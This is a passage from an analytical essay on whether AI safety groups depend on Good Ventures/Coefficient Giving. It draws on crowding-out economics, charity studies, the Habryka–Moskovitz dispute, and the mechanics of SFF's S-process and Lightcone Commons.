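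## Does a dominant donor drive other donors away?

How much a group depends on one donor depends on who else would have funded it, and the dominant donor may have influenced that too. If Good Ventures' money has discouraged other donors for ten years, then Good Ventures is also the reason that a group it funds has nobody else to ask. Economists call it crowding out when one gift reduces what other people give, and they have studied it since the 1980s, mostly for government grants to charities.

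### The theory

Consider a man with $100, who can keep the money or give some of it to a charity. He cares equally about his own consumption and about the charity's total income, whoever supplies it, so he tries to make the product of the two as large as possible. If he gives g and other people give o, the product is (100 − g) × (g + o). The two factors always add up to 100 + o, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. He therefore gives:

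g = (100 − o) / 2

With no other donors, he gives $50. If an outsider gives $20, he gives $40 and the charity gets $60, so the outsider's $20 raises its income by only $10. If the $20 comes instead from a tax on him, he has $80 left and gives $30. The charity then gets $50, the same as if the government had done nothing.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that this neutrality doesn't depend on people having the same tastes. The reason is easiest to see when they do, as in the example, where each giver consumes exactly as much as the charity receives and gives the rest. If n givers have W dollars between them and the charity receives G, their gifts add up to W − nG. That total must equal G, so G = W/(n + 1), which depends on the givers' combined money but not on how it is divided among them. Two givers with $100 each provide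 $66.67 in total. If $20 moves from one to the other, the richer gives $53.33 and the poorer $13.33, for the same total.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalized the result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). The result holds only when money moves among people who already give and all of them keep giving. Warr noted that his proof doesn't extend directly to a world with several public goods.

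A private foundation doesn't tax other donors, so full neutrality is the wrong benchmark for Good Ventures. The outsider's gift is the better comparison, and the man offset half of it by giving less. How much he offsets depends on how generous he is. Suppose he has $100 and wants the charity's income to equal only a tenth of his own money and everyone else's gifts combined. Alone, he gives $10. If an outsider gives $5, he wants a total of $10.50 and gives $5.50, which offsets 90% of the outsider's gift. In this theory, donors with only a minor interest in the cause pull back the most.

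The theory also implies that one very rich donor can displace all the others. The man in the first example gives nothing once others give $100 or more. If a donor with $300 and the same tastes joins him, she gives $150, so he gives nothing. James Andreoni showed in 1988 that when there are many potential donors, only the richest gives (recounted in Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*). Andreoni pointed out that the theory can't describe the American Red Cross or National Public Radio, which have very many donors. Nor does it describe AI safety, where Jaan Tallinn and the donors to the Long-Term Future Fund kept giving alongside a much richer couple.

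Andreoni (1990) explained this in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* by what he called a "warm glow", the satisfaction people also get from giving, which somebody else's gift cannot provide. Guilt and social pressure work in a similar way. The table shows what happens if the man values a dollar from someone else half as much as a dollar of his own.

| Situation | He gives if he cares only about the total | Charity gets | He gives with a warm glow | Charity gets |
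|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gives | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An outsider gives $20 | $40 | $60 | $45 | $65 |
| A tax takes $20 from him for the charity | $30 | $50 | $35 | $55 |

If donors get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, crowding out is only partial, even when the other money comes from their own taxes. AI safety donors also disagree about which groups are good, which gives them another reason not to treat each other's money as a substitute for their own. A donor who thinks Good Ventures funds the wrong research has no reason to give less when Good Ventures gives more.

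### Evidence from charities

Crowding out is hard to measure because the same events attract both grants and donations. After a hurricane, the government and the public both give more to charities that house people, so grants can seem to increase donations even if they reduce them. Economists therefore look for changes in grants that are unrelated to a charity's popularity. In 1998, Abigail Payne found no crowding out in a simple comparison of American charities. When she used only the variation in grants that was explained by how much a state transferred to individuals overall, she found that each extra dollar of grants reduced donations by about 50 cents.

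Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tested whether private donations drop after a government grant because donors give less or because charities cut back on fundraising. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, mostly in human services, housing and community work. An extra $1,000 in government grants lowered private donations by $727. The charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which lost them $772 in donations, while donors gave $45 more for a given amount of fundraising. Counting the savings on fundraising, the average charity was $410 better off for each extra $1,000 in grants. When Andreoni and Payne changed which kinds of charities they included, donors' own reactions accounted for as much as 30% of the drop, and reduced fundraising for the rest.

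The charities gave up a very profitable activity, since each dollar spent on fundraising brought in more than five. Andreoni and Payne suggest that managers see fundraising as a necessary evil. They can't keep the surplus for themselves, and both donors and charity watchdogs dislike high fundraising costs. A grant lets them spend less time on fundraising and more on their real work. Managers of AI safety groups, many of whom are researchers, probably feel the same way.

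British evidence is more favorable to grants. The UK's Community Fund distributed lottery money to charities through committees that saw assessors' scores but did not have to follow them. An application could succeed at one meeting with a score that would have been too low at another where money was tighter. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) uses these differences to compare successful and unsuccessful applicants of similar quality. It covers 5,071 applications from 2002 to 2005, of which 61% succeeded. The median grant was about £139,000.

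The winners' incomes rose by just over 20% on average relative to the losers', and the result was much the same among applicants who had narrowly won or lost. If grants had only replaced other income, there would have been no difference. Among charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each £1 of grant added about £1 to total income over five years, so other income stayed about the same. Among those with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, it added £1.64, but that figure is imprecise. When the comparison was limited to charities of this size that had narrowly won or lost at the same meeting, each £1 added only 48 pence over the first three years and £1.11 over five, which suggests that other income dropped while the grant was being paid and recovered later. The economists found no clear effect on charities with incomes above £1 million, for which the grants were small.

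These grants were large enough to make the comparison with AI safety worthwhile. Among the charities with incomes under £100,000, the median winner had an income of £54,000 and the median grant was about £120,000. Spread over three years, such a grant would supply roughly 40% of a typical winner's income. Winners also seemed more likely to survive. Andreoni and colleagues counted a charity as closed if it had stopped reporting its income and, after adjusting for other differences, estimated that winners closed at a 27% lower rate. Still, most charities that the lottery turned down carried on. In the fourth year after the decision, 82% of them reported an income, compared with 86% of the winners.

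The British and American results may differ partly because lottery grants usually paid for new projects, for which the charities might not have sought other money. A grant that replaces a charity's existing income gives its managers more reason to stop fundraising.

De Wit and Bekkers combined the results of many such studies in *Government support and charitable donations* (2017). About two thirds of the estimates showed crowding out and a third showed the opposite, crowding in. In experiments, an extra $1 of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average, while in real-world data it was associated with an increase of 6 cents.

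Part of the gap probably comes from what donors know. In a typical experiment, participants learn exactly what others have contributed. Real donors may not hear about a government grant until long after they have given, if at all. The 6-cent estimate may also be biased, because some of the field studies didn't correct for the hurricane problem. Gayle (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to variation in the relative strength of two effects, the donors' own reaction and the change in the charity's fundraising. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking reviewed four theories of how public money affects donations and concluded that none adequately explains the spread of results.

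### From government grants to a dominant foundation

AI safety's main funders resemble the participants in the experiments more than they resemble the public. There are only about a dozen, they follow each other's grants, and many know each other personally. Canadian data suggest that this matters. According to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, Canadians who gave directly to a charity gave more when it received a government grant, apparently because they took the grant as a sign of quality, while foundations gave less. Andreoni and Payne argue that foundations already know more about charities than individuals do, so they learn little from a grant. On this evidence, a Good Ventures grant should make another foundation less likely to give to the same group.

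The experiments also differ from AI safety in that participants usually keep whatever they don't give, whereas a foundation that skips one group normally funds another. The money then stays in the field even though the first group has lost a donor, which is the funging described earlier. The field loses money only if the donor keeps it or gives it to other causes, or if someone who would have become a donor never does. None of the charity studies could detect this last kind of loss, because they all used charities' income, which doesn't show donors who never appeared.

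The closest private comparison is MacKenzie Scott, who has made very large unrestricted gifts. Philanthropy experts worried that other donors would conclude that her grantees no longer needed them. Fortune (2022) reported that in a survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), 52% of grantees said her gift had made fundraising easier and 35% said it had no effect. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Things We Just Learned About MacKenzie Scott's Giving* reported that fundraising suffered for roughly 13%. More than 60% of grantees had cited the gift to other funders as evidence of their credibility. CEP's *Breaking the Mold* (2025) cites a five-year analysis of the Ballmer Group's large unrestricted grants, which also found that the feared damage to fundraising mostly had not occurred.

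These are mainly grantees' own impressions, which gratitude may have made too favorable. *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh 2025) compared 567 of Scott's recipients with similar nonprofits that got nothing from her. Within two years, the recipients had received additional contributions worth 64% of the average gift. If that sum comes on top of Scott's money, her gifts attracted a lot of money from other donors. If it includes her money, other donors cut their giving by about 36 cents for each dollar she gave.

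Even on the favorable reading, the comparison with Scott understates how much Good Ventures could drive other donors away. Neither Scott's grantees nor their other donors could count on a second gift from her. Good Ventures has repeatedly renewed its support for many AI safety groups, so the groups and other donors could reasonably expect it to fund them again the next year. That expectation gives other donors a reason to give elsewhere and managers a reason to stop fundraising.

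### The dispute between Habryka and Moskovitz

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He also worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, which distributed some of Tallinn's money. In 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund either project and had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. He considered Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how concentrated funding had become.

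Habryka said he designed Lightspeed so that other donors could join Tallinn. He had asked Open Philanthropy to help pay for building and running it, not for money to give away. By his account, after six months of delays, and before he had properly explained his plans, its staff told him they would fund only LessWrong. He stopped working on Lightspeed largely for that reason. He said much of the discouragement came in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them.

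Another participant in the discussion objected that Tallinn was already a willing donor and could pay for his own grant programs, and that money from Open Philanthropy would only have made them more dependent on the funder they were supposed to counterbalance. Habryka agreed that letting Tallinn pay was not a crazy decision. But he said the refusal had made it much harder to work on Lightspeed, and that years of being discouraged had done more damage than the missing money.

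Moskovitz said he too wanted more donors, and he did not defend the decision. He said that having Good Ventures as the sole funder had got in the way of attracting them, and that he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka. He regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. He had thought the problem was solving itself when the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, briefly became major donors. He wrote that this had felt like momentum, but that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true.

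Moskovitz's admission that his dominance discouraged other donors is more credible because it goes against his interest, but it doesn't confirm the details. He said in the same discussion that he did not work from Open Philanthropy's office and trusted Habryka's impression of its staff over his own. The account of what the staff said therefore rests on Habryka, an applicant they had turned down.

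Lightcone Commons now offers the kind of grant process Habryka wanted, and it has several donors. So donors will use such a process once somebody builds it, at least in a year when AI is prominent and many people have new money. Whether they would have used one in 2023 is much less certain.

The two men disagreed more sharply about what attracts donors. Moskovitz thought that the movement's stranger projects had made it less appealing to other funders, and he connected this to his own growing reluctance to support them. Habryka thought that such projects had drawn in Tallinn and two cryptocurrency billionaires, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and he gave Open Philanthropy some credit for having supported the projects. If he is right, Open Philanthropy helped attract some of the existing donors before it discouraged new ones in 2023. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these three would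 have stayed away without Open Philanthropy, and neither man offered evidence that could settle the question.

### Donors who never appeared and fundraisers nobody hired

Critics also say that senior figures in effective altruism discouraged people from earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The reasoning was that the movement had plenty of money and too few people to use it well. Moskovitz described a similar mood, writing that "the capital felt ~infinite". Steering people away from these careers takes longer to reverse than discouraging gifts, because a donor who stopped giving can start again right away, while a researcher who never went into finance would first have to build a well-paid career.

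The donations in question were modest compared with Good Ventures' spending. One rough estimate from late 2024 assumed that the movement had about 10,000 people and that a tenth of them were earning to give. It put what that tenth could donate at $25 million to $50 million a year across all causes, at most about a twentieth of what the movement was then giving away. The estimate is based on typical salaries, though, and a single successful company founder could have given more than that.

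Another complaint is that when a large funder pays exactly what a group's planned work will cost, the group has nothing left for finding other donors. Suppose a lab needs $2 million for research and gets $2 million. To hire a fundraiser for $100,000, it would have to cut some research that its main funder has approved. If fundraising paid off as well as it did for the charities Andreoni and Payne studied, that $100,000 would bring in more than $500,000. AI safety groups ask a few rich people and foundations rather than the general public, so their return could be far higher or close to nothing. Still, grants sized this way can cause the lapse in fundraising seen in the American data, even if no manager is lazy.

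The field as a whole can become less dependent on Coefficient Giving only if other donors give more in total or Coefficient Giving gives less. If Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the field's money in 2025, groups got 72% of their money from it on average, weighted by budget. One lab can lower its own percentage by winning a grant from SFF, but SFF then has less to give other labs.

### Coefficient Giving as a recruiter of donors

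Coefficient Giving answers these charges by saying it has worked to bring in other donors. In late 2024, a member of its AI governance team wrote that its global catastrophic risks staff regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists. In the previous year, they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. If a proposal was strong but didn't suit Good Ventures, they would recommend it to other donors.

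Habryka replied that at least 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, and he offered to bet on a figure above 90%. His example was a pooled fund that was to receive about $20 million a year from other donors for four years. If Open Philanthropy gets half the credit for attracting that money, its share of the credit is $10 million a year, compared with the roughly $600 million a year that Good Ventures gave on its advice. About three such funds would be needed to bring Good Ventures' share down to 95%. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker rejected the 95% figure, particularly for AI governance, and Habryka conceded that he knew less about that area.

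In 2025, roughly $200 million of the $1 billion total came from other donors. If Coefficient Giving gets credit for half of that, that share makes up about 11% of the money it influenced, roughly twice what Habryka allowed. These figures show that a dominant funder can bring in substantial money from other donors, and that Open Philanthropy was doing much less of this when most of today's AI safety groups were young. But they cover all causes, so the amount of new money that reached AI safety is unclear.

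A funder that advises its own potential replacements also creates a new kind of dependence. If twenty donors hear about groups from the same advisers, a group's chances of getting a grant from each of them are not independent. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker said that these donors turned down most of its recommendations, so they don't follow it blindly. But they may never hear of a group that it doesn't recommend.

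### Refusals and grants as signals

Other donors can learn from a dominant funder's decisions, whether or not it advises them, and there is decent evidence that a grant helps a charity attract other donations. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel found strong evidence from nonprofits' tax returns that government grants attract private donations, which is what we would expect if donors treat the grants as a mark of quality. He suggested that the effect is larger for newer charities. Andreoni and colleagues also found signs of this in the lottery data, although a charity's size mattered more than its age. Most AI safety groups are young and do work that outsiders find hard to assess, so an early grant from Open Philanthropy may have been worth considerably more than its face value.

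How much a refusal harms a group depends on how much of the field other donors think the funder covers. Suppose half of all new groups are good. Funder X supports 90% of the good groups and 30% of the weak ones. Funder Y, which has little staff time and many restrictions, supports only 30% of the good groups and 10% of the weak ones. A group with a grant from either funder has a 75% chance of being good. A refusal from X lowers a group's chance of being good from the initial 50% to about 13%, while a refusal from Y lowers it only to about 44%.

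Open Philanthropy described itself as a funder like Y. Its grantmaker wrote in 2024 that it declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, for many different reasons, and that most guesses he had seen about those reasons were wrong. Habryka wrote that this had not always been so, and that until late 2023 Open Philanthropy staff had told him it would be extraordinary for them to reject a grant that most of them thought was much better than average. The grantmaker denied that a refusal had ever meant that most staff did not think this of a grant.

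The effect on other donors depended on how they interpreted Open Philanthropy's refusals. If they took a refusal as evidence that a group was weak when it actually meant little, they would have passed over many good groups. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy refused, may have been one of them. The mistake would have grown worse in 2024, when Good Ventures began to rule out whole areas for reasons that had little to do with the quality of individual groups. A funder can reduce the damage by stating publicly what it will not fund. One participant in the 2024 discussion said that if people knew Good Ventures was closed to a niche they cared about, some might earn money to fund it themselves.

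No study has directly measured the harm from refusals. The British lottery comparison can't, because it measures the gap between winners and losers, which would be the same whether grants raised the winners' other income or refusals lowered the losers'.

These effects can all be present at the same group, and they lead to different predictions about what happens if the dominant donor leaves.

| Effect on the group | While the dominant donor pays | If it leaves |
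|---|---|---|
| Other donors think the need is met | They give to other groups | They may return quickly, once they hear about the gap |
| The group neglects fundraising | It knows few other donors | It needs months or years to find them |
| Other donors treat a refusal as a bad sign | No harm to this group | They may stay away just when the group needs them |
| Other donors treat a grant as a good sign | They give more | The group loses the endorsement along with the money |

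Crowding out makes a group look more dependent than it is only in the first case. In the other cases, the group really is in danger, even if the donor's own conduct caused that danger.

### When a donor built the group and discouraged its alternatives

Suppose a lab spends $3 million a year and needs at least $2 million to stay open. Its dominant donor gives $2.7 million. If that donor left tomorrow, everyone else together would give $1 million, and the lab would close. But if the donor had never entered the field, there would be more other donors, and the lab would have had more practice raising money from them. It would now have $2.2 million a year, enough to stay open.

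The lab would close without the donor's next grant, so its survival now depends on that donor. Over the lab's whole history, though, the donor has made the difference between a $2.2 million lab and a $3 million one. The counterfactual test holds everything up to the present fixed, so it takes the shortage of other donors as a given, even if the dominant donor helped cause it. By this test, a donor can become more important to a group by driving its other supporters away. The test is still the right one for a funder deciding whether to renew a grant, but it is a poor basis for praising the funder's record.

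How far this applies to Good Ventures depends on how many donors it discouraged. Suppose, generously, that Lightspeed would have raised $45 million in 2025, as much as Manifund expected Lightcone Commons to give in 2026, and that more earning to give would have added $50 million, all for AI safety. Other funders would then have given about $252 million in 2025 instead of $157 million. Coefficient Giving would still have dominated the field, with 62% of the funding instead of 72%. But the extra $95 million could have covered the entire budgets of about 30 groups that each spend $3 million a year, so the missing donors could have determined whether a group of that size had an alternative funder.

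## Could Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have paid instead?

Jaan Tallinn has funded AI safety groups through SFF every year since 2019, so he is the most obvious alternative funder if Good Ventures had not paid. Whether he would have funded a particular group depends on how much he was willing to spend, whether SFF's evaluators liked the group, and how strong the other applicants were. It also depends on SFF's method, which can leave a group with nothing because another funder has already supported it.

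### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curves usually fall, because a group spends its first dollars on what matters most. Software then takes the evaluators in turn, each time giving money to the applicant where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good (SFF, 2023). The evaluators discuss the result, revise their curves and rerun the simulation until their last meeting. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, which let him control how much money each of them directs. He can also adjust the final amounts.

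In an invented example, two evaluators, Nora and Omar, have $400,000 to give to three applicants and spend $100,000 per turn. The table shows how much each evaluator values an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Nora's values | Omar's values |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | 10, 7, 3 | 6, 3, 1 |
| Rook | 8, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Slate | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 2 |

Nora starts by giving $100,000 to Quill, and Omar gives $100,000 to Slate. Nora now values Rook's first $100,000 at 8 and Quill's second at 7, so she picks Rook. Omar values Slate's second $100,000 at 5 and Quill's second at 3, so he picks Slate again. Slate ends up with $200,000 and the others with $100,000 each.

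If the software had averaged the two sets of numbers instead, Quill would have received $200,000 and Slate $100,000. Taking turns helps an applicant that one evaluator loves and the other thinks is nearly worthless. SFF intends this effect, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about.

Now suppose Open Philanthropy has already given Quill $200,000. Both evaluators start from Quill's third $100,000, which Nora values at 3 and Omar at 1, and neither picks it. Rook and Slate get $200,000 each. Someone reading the list of grants might conclude that SFF had no interest in Quill, although SFF would have given it $100,000 if Open Philanthropy had given it nothing.

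An SFF grant can depend on very few people. The 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three teams. The three-person "Freedom Track" directed $14.0 million, nearly as much as the six people on the main track, though SFF had planned for it to direct only $2 million to $4 million. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), those three evaluators accounted for all but $12,000 of the $1.01 million recommended for PIBBSS, a research program. SFF changes its evaluators regularly, so a grantee that did well one year may face evaluators who are less inclined to fund it the next. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, got $1.15 million in the 2024 round and about $430,000 in the 2025 round.

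### Speculation Grants and matching pledges

An SFF round takes six to eight months. To get money to applicants sooner, SFF gives some trusted people budgets for Speculation Grants, which usually arrive within a month of approval. SFF later deducts this advance from the amount recommended in the round. If the advance was larger, the group keeps it and gets nothing more. The advance is also almost a requirement for entry, since over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Many of the advances in 2025 were between $10,000 and $40,000, enough to keep a researcher or two working but not to replace a large lab's main funder.

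In 2025 SFF also began offering some of its money as matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to match outside donations at a set rate, up to a limit. At a rate of 3, a $300,000 pledge pays out in full once other donors have given $100,000. At a rate of 0.5, they must give $600,000. Applicants choose whether to take part of their funding this way, and the software raises the ratings of those that do, because the pledge should draw in outside money. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million (28%) of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

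SFF wants the pledges to bring in other donors and make groups more independent, but they do little to protect a group that loses a dominant donor. SFF offered FAR.AI $919,000 in 2025, of which $719,000 depended on outside gifts. If FAR.AI's other donors had all left, Tallinn would have owed it only $200,000.

### How much could SFF have covered?

The table compares SFF's yearly totals with the amounts it planned to distribute and did distribute through its grant rounds. The yearly totals come from Longterm Wiki's copy of SFF's homepage, and the figures for the rounds through 2024 come from *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

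| Year | SFF's total, $ million | Planned for rounds, $ million | Distributed through rounds, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1–2 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 5 | 3.3–4.5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 20 | 17–22 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13–18 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 33 | 19–31 | 32.7 |
| 2024 | 41 | 6–19 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 35 | 10–20 | 34.9 |
| 2026, main round only | – | 14–28 | 63.6 |

The 2023 figures leave out $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, which SFF announced together with its own grants. In 2024 about $17 million went out separately from the rounds, some of it through a committee that picks grantees without waiting for applications. The two figures for 2022 differ slightly, perhaps because SFF assigned some grants to a different year. For 2026 SFF planned to distribute a total of $20 million to $40 million, including $6 million to $12 million through smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare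 and human enhancement. The main round alone far exceeded the planned total, although Moskovitz supplied nearly half of the round's money.

According to an outside tally of the 89 organizations in the 2025 round, about $29.4 million, or 86% of the money, went to AI.

In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. If Tallinn had dropped all his own grantees, SFF's $41 million could have covered about a quarter of that. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's figure rose to $351 million while SFF's total fell to $35 million, so SFF could have covered only a tenth. For 2026, Tallinn's part of SFF's main round and the $10 million he offered to Lightcone Commons together equal about 4% of the $1 billion that Manifund expects from Coefficient Giving.

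Tallinn would not have dropped all his grantees, so the more realistic question is how much more he might have given. SFF's 2025 round exceeded the top of its planned range by $14.9 million, and Benjamin Todd, an evaluator in the 2024 round, wrote that SFF had overspent that year too because the opportunities were so good. Another $14.9 million in 2025 would have replaced about 4% of what Coefficient Giving committed. It could have kept about five groups with budgets of $3 million running, or about 30 with budgets of $500,000. So if the groups in trouble were small, SFF could have rescued a larger share of grantees than the share of the money it replaced.

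Most SFF grants are small. About half of those in the 2025 round were below $250,000, and the largest was $2.0 million, to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. Coefficient Giving's grant to FAR.AI averages $9.6 million a year, and its renewal grant to Epoch AI averages about $23 million a year. SFF could have helped start either group, but no grant from its rounds has been large enough to run them at their present size. Considering money alone, the case that Good Ventures is irreplaceable is therefore stronger for the size of today's large groups than for their founding.

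Even a small rescue would have taken a grant away from another applicant unless Tallinn spent more. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists groups that SFF's evaluators wanted to fund further if other donors would pay, and SFF published a similar list in 2024.

Evaluators' time is also scarce. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an SFF evaluator four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 panel had over 200 applications. SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz regularly spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down. If Coefficient Giving dropped dozens of groups at once, SFF would struggle to judge them properly, however much money it had.

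### Did the two funders want the same groups?

SFF has supported several of Open Philanthropy's main grantees, including MATS, FAR.AI and Epoch AI, but Redwood Research doesn't appear in the lists of grants from SFF's main rounds in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The evaluators may not have wanted to fund Redwood, but it may also never have applied, or it may have looked well funded already, like Quill in the example.

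Tallinn has been more willing to back unusual or politically awkward work. Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures was not funding in late 2024, including most research on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how rational agents reason and choose. SFF gave $244,000 to a network for this research in the 2025 round. In 2024 it gave $2.8 million to the Center for AI Safety and its political arm, neither of which Open Philanthropy was funding, and $288,000 to the Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy had refused to fund.

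Some of SFF's recommendations are further from Good Ventures' interests. In 2024 it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, although two evaluators publicly disowned the grant. Oliver Habryka's list of causes that Tallinn has funded includes longevity research and campaigns for the legal rights of rivers. A group that Good Ventures found too strange therefore had a fair chance with Tallinn, but we can't infer much from this about whether he would have replaced Good Ventures at a conventional research lab.

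In 2026 the difference became harder to see, because Moskovitz also gave money through SFF. SFF lists $3.0 million from him to Lightcone Infrastructure, whose leader, Habryka, had accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging his work. It also lists $480,000 from him to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Moskovitz may have chosen these groups himself or trusted the evaluators who did. Either way, a group that Coefficient Giving turns down can now still get Moskovitz's money.

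### The higher bar

Todd estimated that to win support in SFF's 2024 round, groups that could not get money from Good Ventures had to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as other groups. He said this was because they could compete for only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

Suppose Good Ventures stops funding three groups that do 1.2, 2 and 4 times as much good per dollar as it requires. SFF will turn down only the weakest group if its bar is 1.5 times as high as Good Ventures', but will fund only the strongest if its bar is 3 times as high. Todd's range is therefore wide enough to change whether many ordinary groups get funded.

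The S-process weakens this effect because evaluators judge the value of each additional dollar to a group rather than the group as a whole. A lab's first $500,000 may be well above SFF's bar even if its last $1 million falls below it. Without Good Ventures, such a lab would be much smaller, but it would close only if it couldn't operate on the smaller sum.

The estimate is one evaluator's judgment about one round, in a post that encouraged people to donate. The bar may also have moved since. More money lowers it only if good applications don't increase as quickly. SFF had almost twice as much money in its 2026 main round as in 2025, but Mowshowitz also saw much better opportunities and would gladly have directed far more money than the round had.

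### Does SFF give less where others already pay?

An evaluator estimating the effect of the next dollar should account for the money a group already has. SFF did this explicitly in late 2023, when Tallinn was the largest funder of both SFF and Lightspeed Grants and many groups applied to both. SFF waited until Lightspeed had set its amounts, then aimed for a total for each group to avoid funding it twice. FAR.AI, for example, got about $473,000 through Lightspeed and $404,000 through SFF. Under that rule, an extra dollar from Lightspeed reduced SFF's grant by a dollar. But most of the money on both sides was Tallinn's, so the case is weaker evidence of how SFF treats other funders' grants.

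After the 2024 round, Todd advised other donors to look for groups that Good Ventures wouldn't support. If he followed this advice as an evaluator, he gave less to groups that Good Ventures already funded. But SFF has no blanket rule against funding them, as its grants to MATS and FAR.AI show.

The best available test is what happened to Tallinn's own grants when Moskovitz joined SFF's 2026 round. The two lists have 46 groups or projects in common, and the table shows their total grants, including matching pledges.

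| Groups in both rounds | Tallinn in 2025, $ million | Tallinn in 2026, $ million | Moskovitz in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 that Moskovitz also funded in 2026 | 13.2 | 8.4 | 15.7 |
| 16 that only Tallinn funded | 8.2 | 9.7 | 0 |

Tallinn's support fell by 37% for groups that Moskovitz also funded and rose by 19% for the others. At FAR.AI, it fell from $919,000 to $104,000 while Moskovitz gave $771,000, so the group's total hardly changed. At SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, it fell from $754,000 to $31,000, and Moskovitz gave $896,000.

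Tallinn's total for the round was $34.3 million in 2025 and $34.1 million in 2026, so the money that Moskovitz saved him at these 30 groups stayed in the field, even though there was funging at the groups themselves. For each dollar Moskovitz gave the 30 groups, Tallinn's support for them fell by about 31 cents, or 47 cents if it would otherwise have grown as it did at the other 16. The comparison is rough because the evaluators and the groups' needs changed between the two years, and Tallinn may have been losing interest in some of the 30 anyway.

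If Tallinn gives less to groups that Moskovitz funds, he would probably give them more if Moskovitz left. His current grants therefore understate what he would give any one group in an emergency, but not what he could give all of them together, since his total giving barely changed.

The two donors may also run short at the same time. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both have much of their wealth invested in AI. If he is right, a crash in AI shares could hurt a group's main donor and its most likely replacement at once.

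### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new grant process, Lightcone Commons, uses a version of the S-process and is open to donors who give away at least $100,000 a year. Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators, who get 2% of the money they direct. The platform takes another 3%. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have been evaluators for both Lightcone Commons and SFF, so a group that failed to persuade SFF may meet some of the same people again.

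In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders provided another $10 million. Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 together. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants and published the results. The next round is not due to finish until January 2027, so Manifund's figure of $45 million for the year suggests that the first round was about twice as large as planned.

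On the tentative figures, the other funders offered about $14.3 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition. Without Moskovitz, they would have offered $9.3 million, which was too little. If Tallinn had enforced the condition strictly and nobody had made up the missing $700,000, $15 million of the $24.3 million round would have depended on Moskovitz's $5 million. Tallinn could also claim credit for $10 million of that money. If one of the anonymous donors had been ready to add $700,000, Moskovitz's effect would have dropped to $5 million, though his share of the round would still have been about a fifth.

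Sharing costs makes it even harder to trace what one donor caused. When several funders on Lightcone Commons want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If three funders giving away $10 million, $5 million and $2 million all want a lab to get $340,000, they pay $200,000, $100,000 and $40,000. If the $5 million funder leaves, the other two pay about $283,000 and $57,000, and the lab still gets $340,000.

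The lab's accounts would show that 29% of the grant came from one donor, but the lab would lose nothing if that donor left, because the two remaining funders would make up the difference. They would then have $100,000 less for everything else, so the projects at the bottom of their lists would lose funding, even though those projects might never have received money from the donor who left.

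## Could wealth from AI companies have paid instead?

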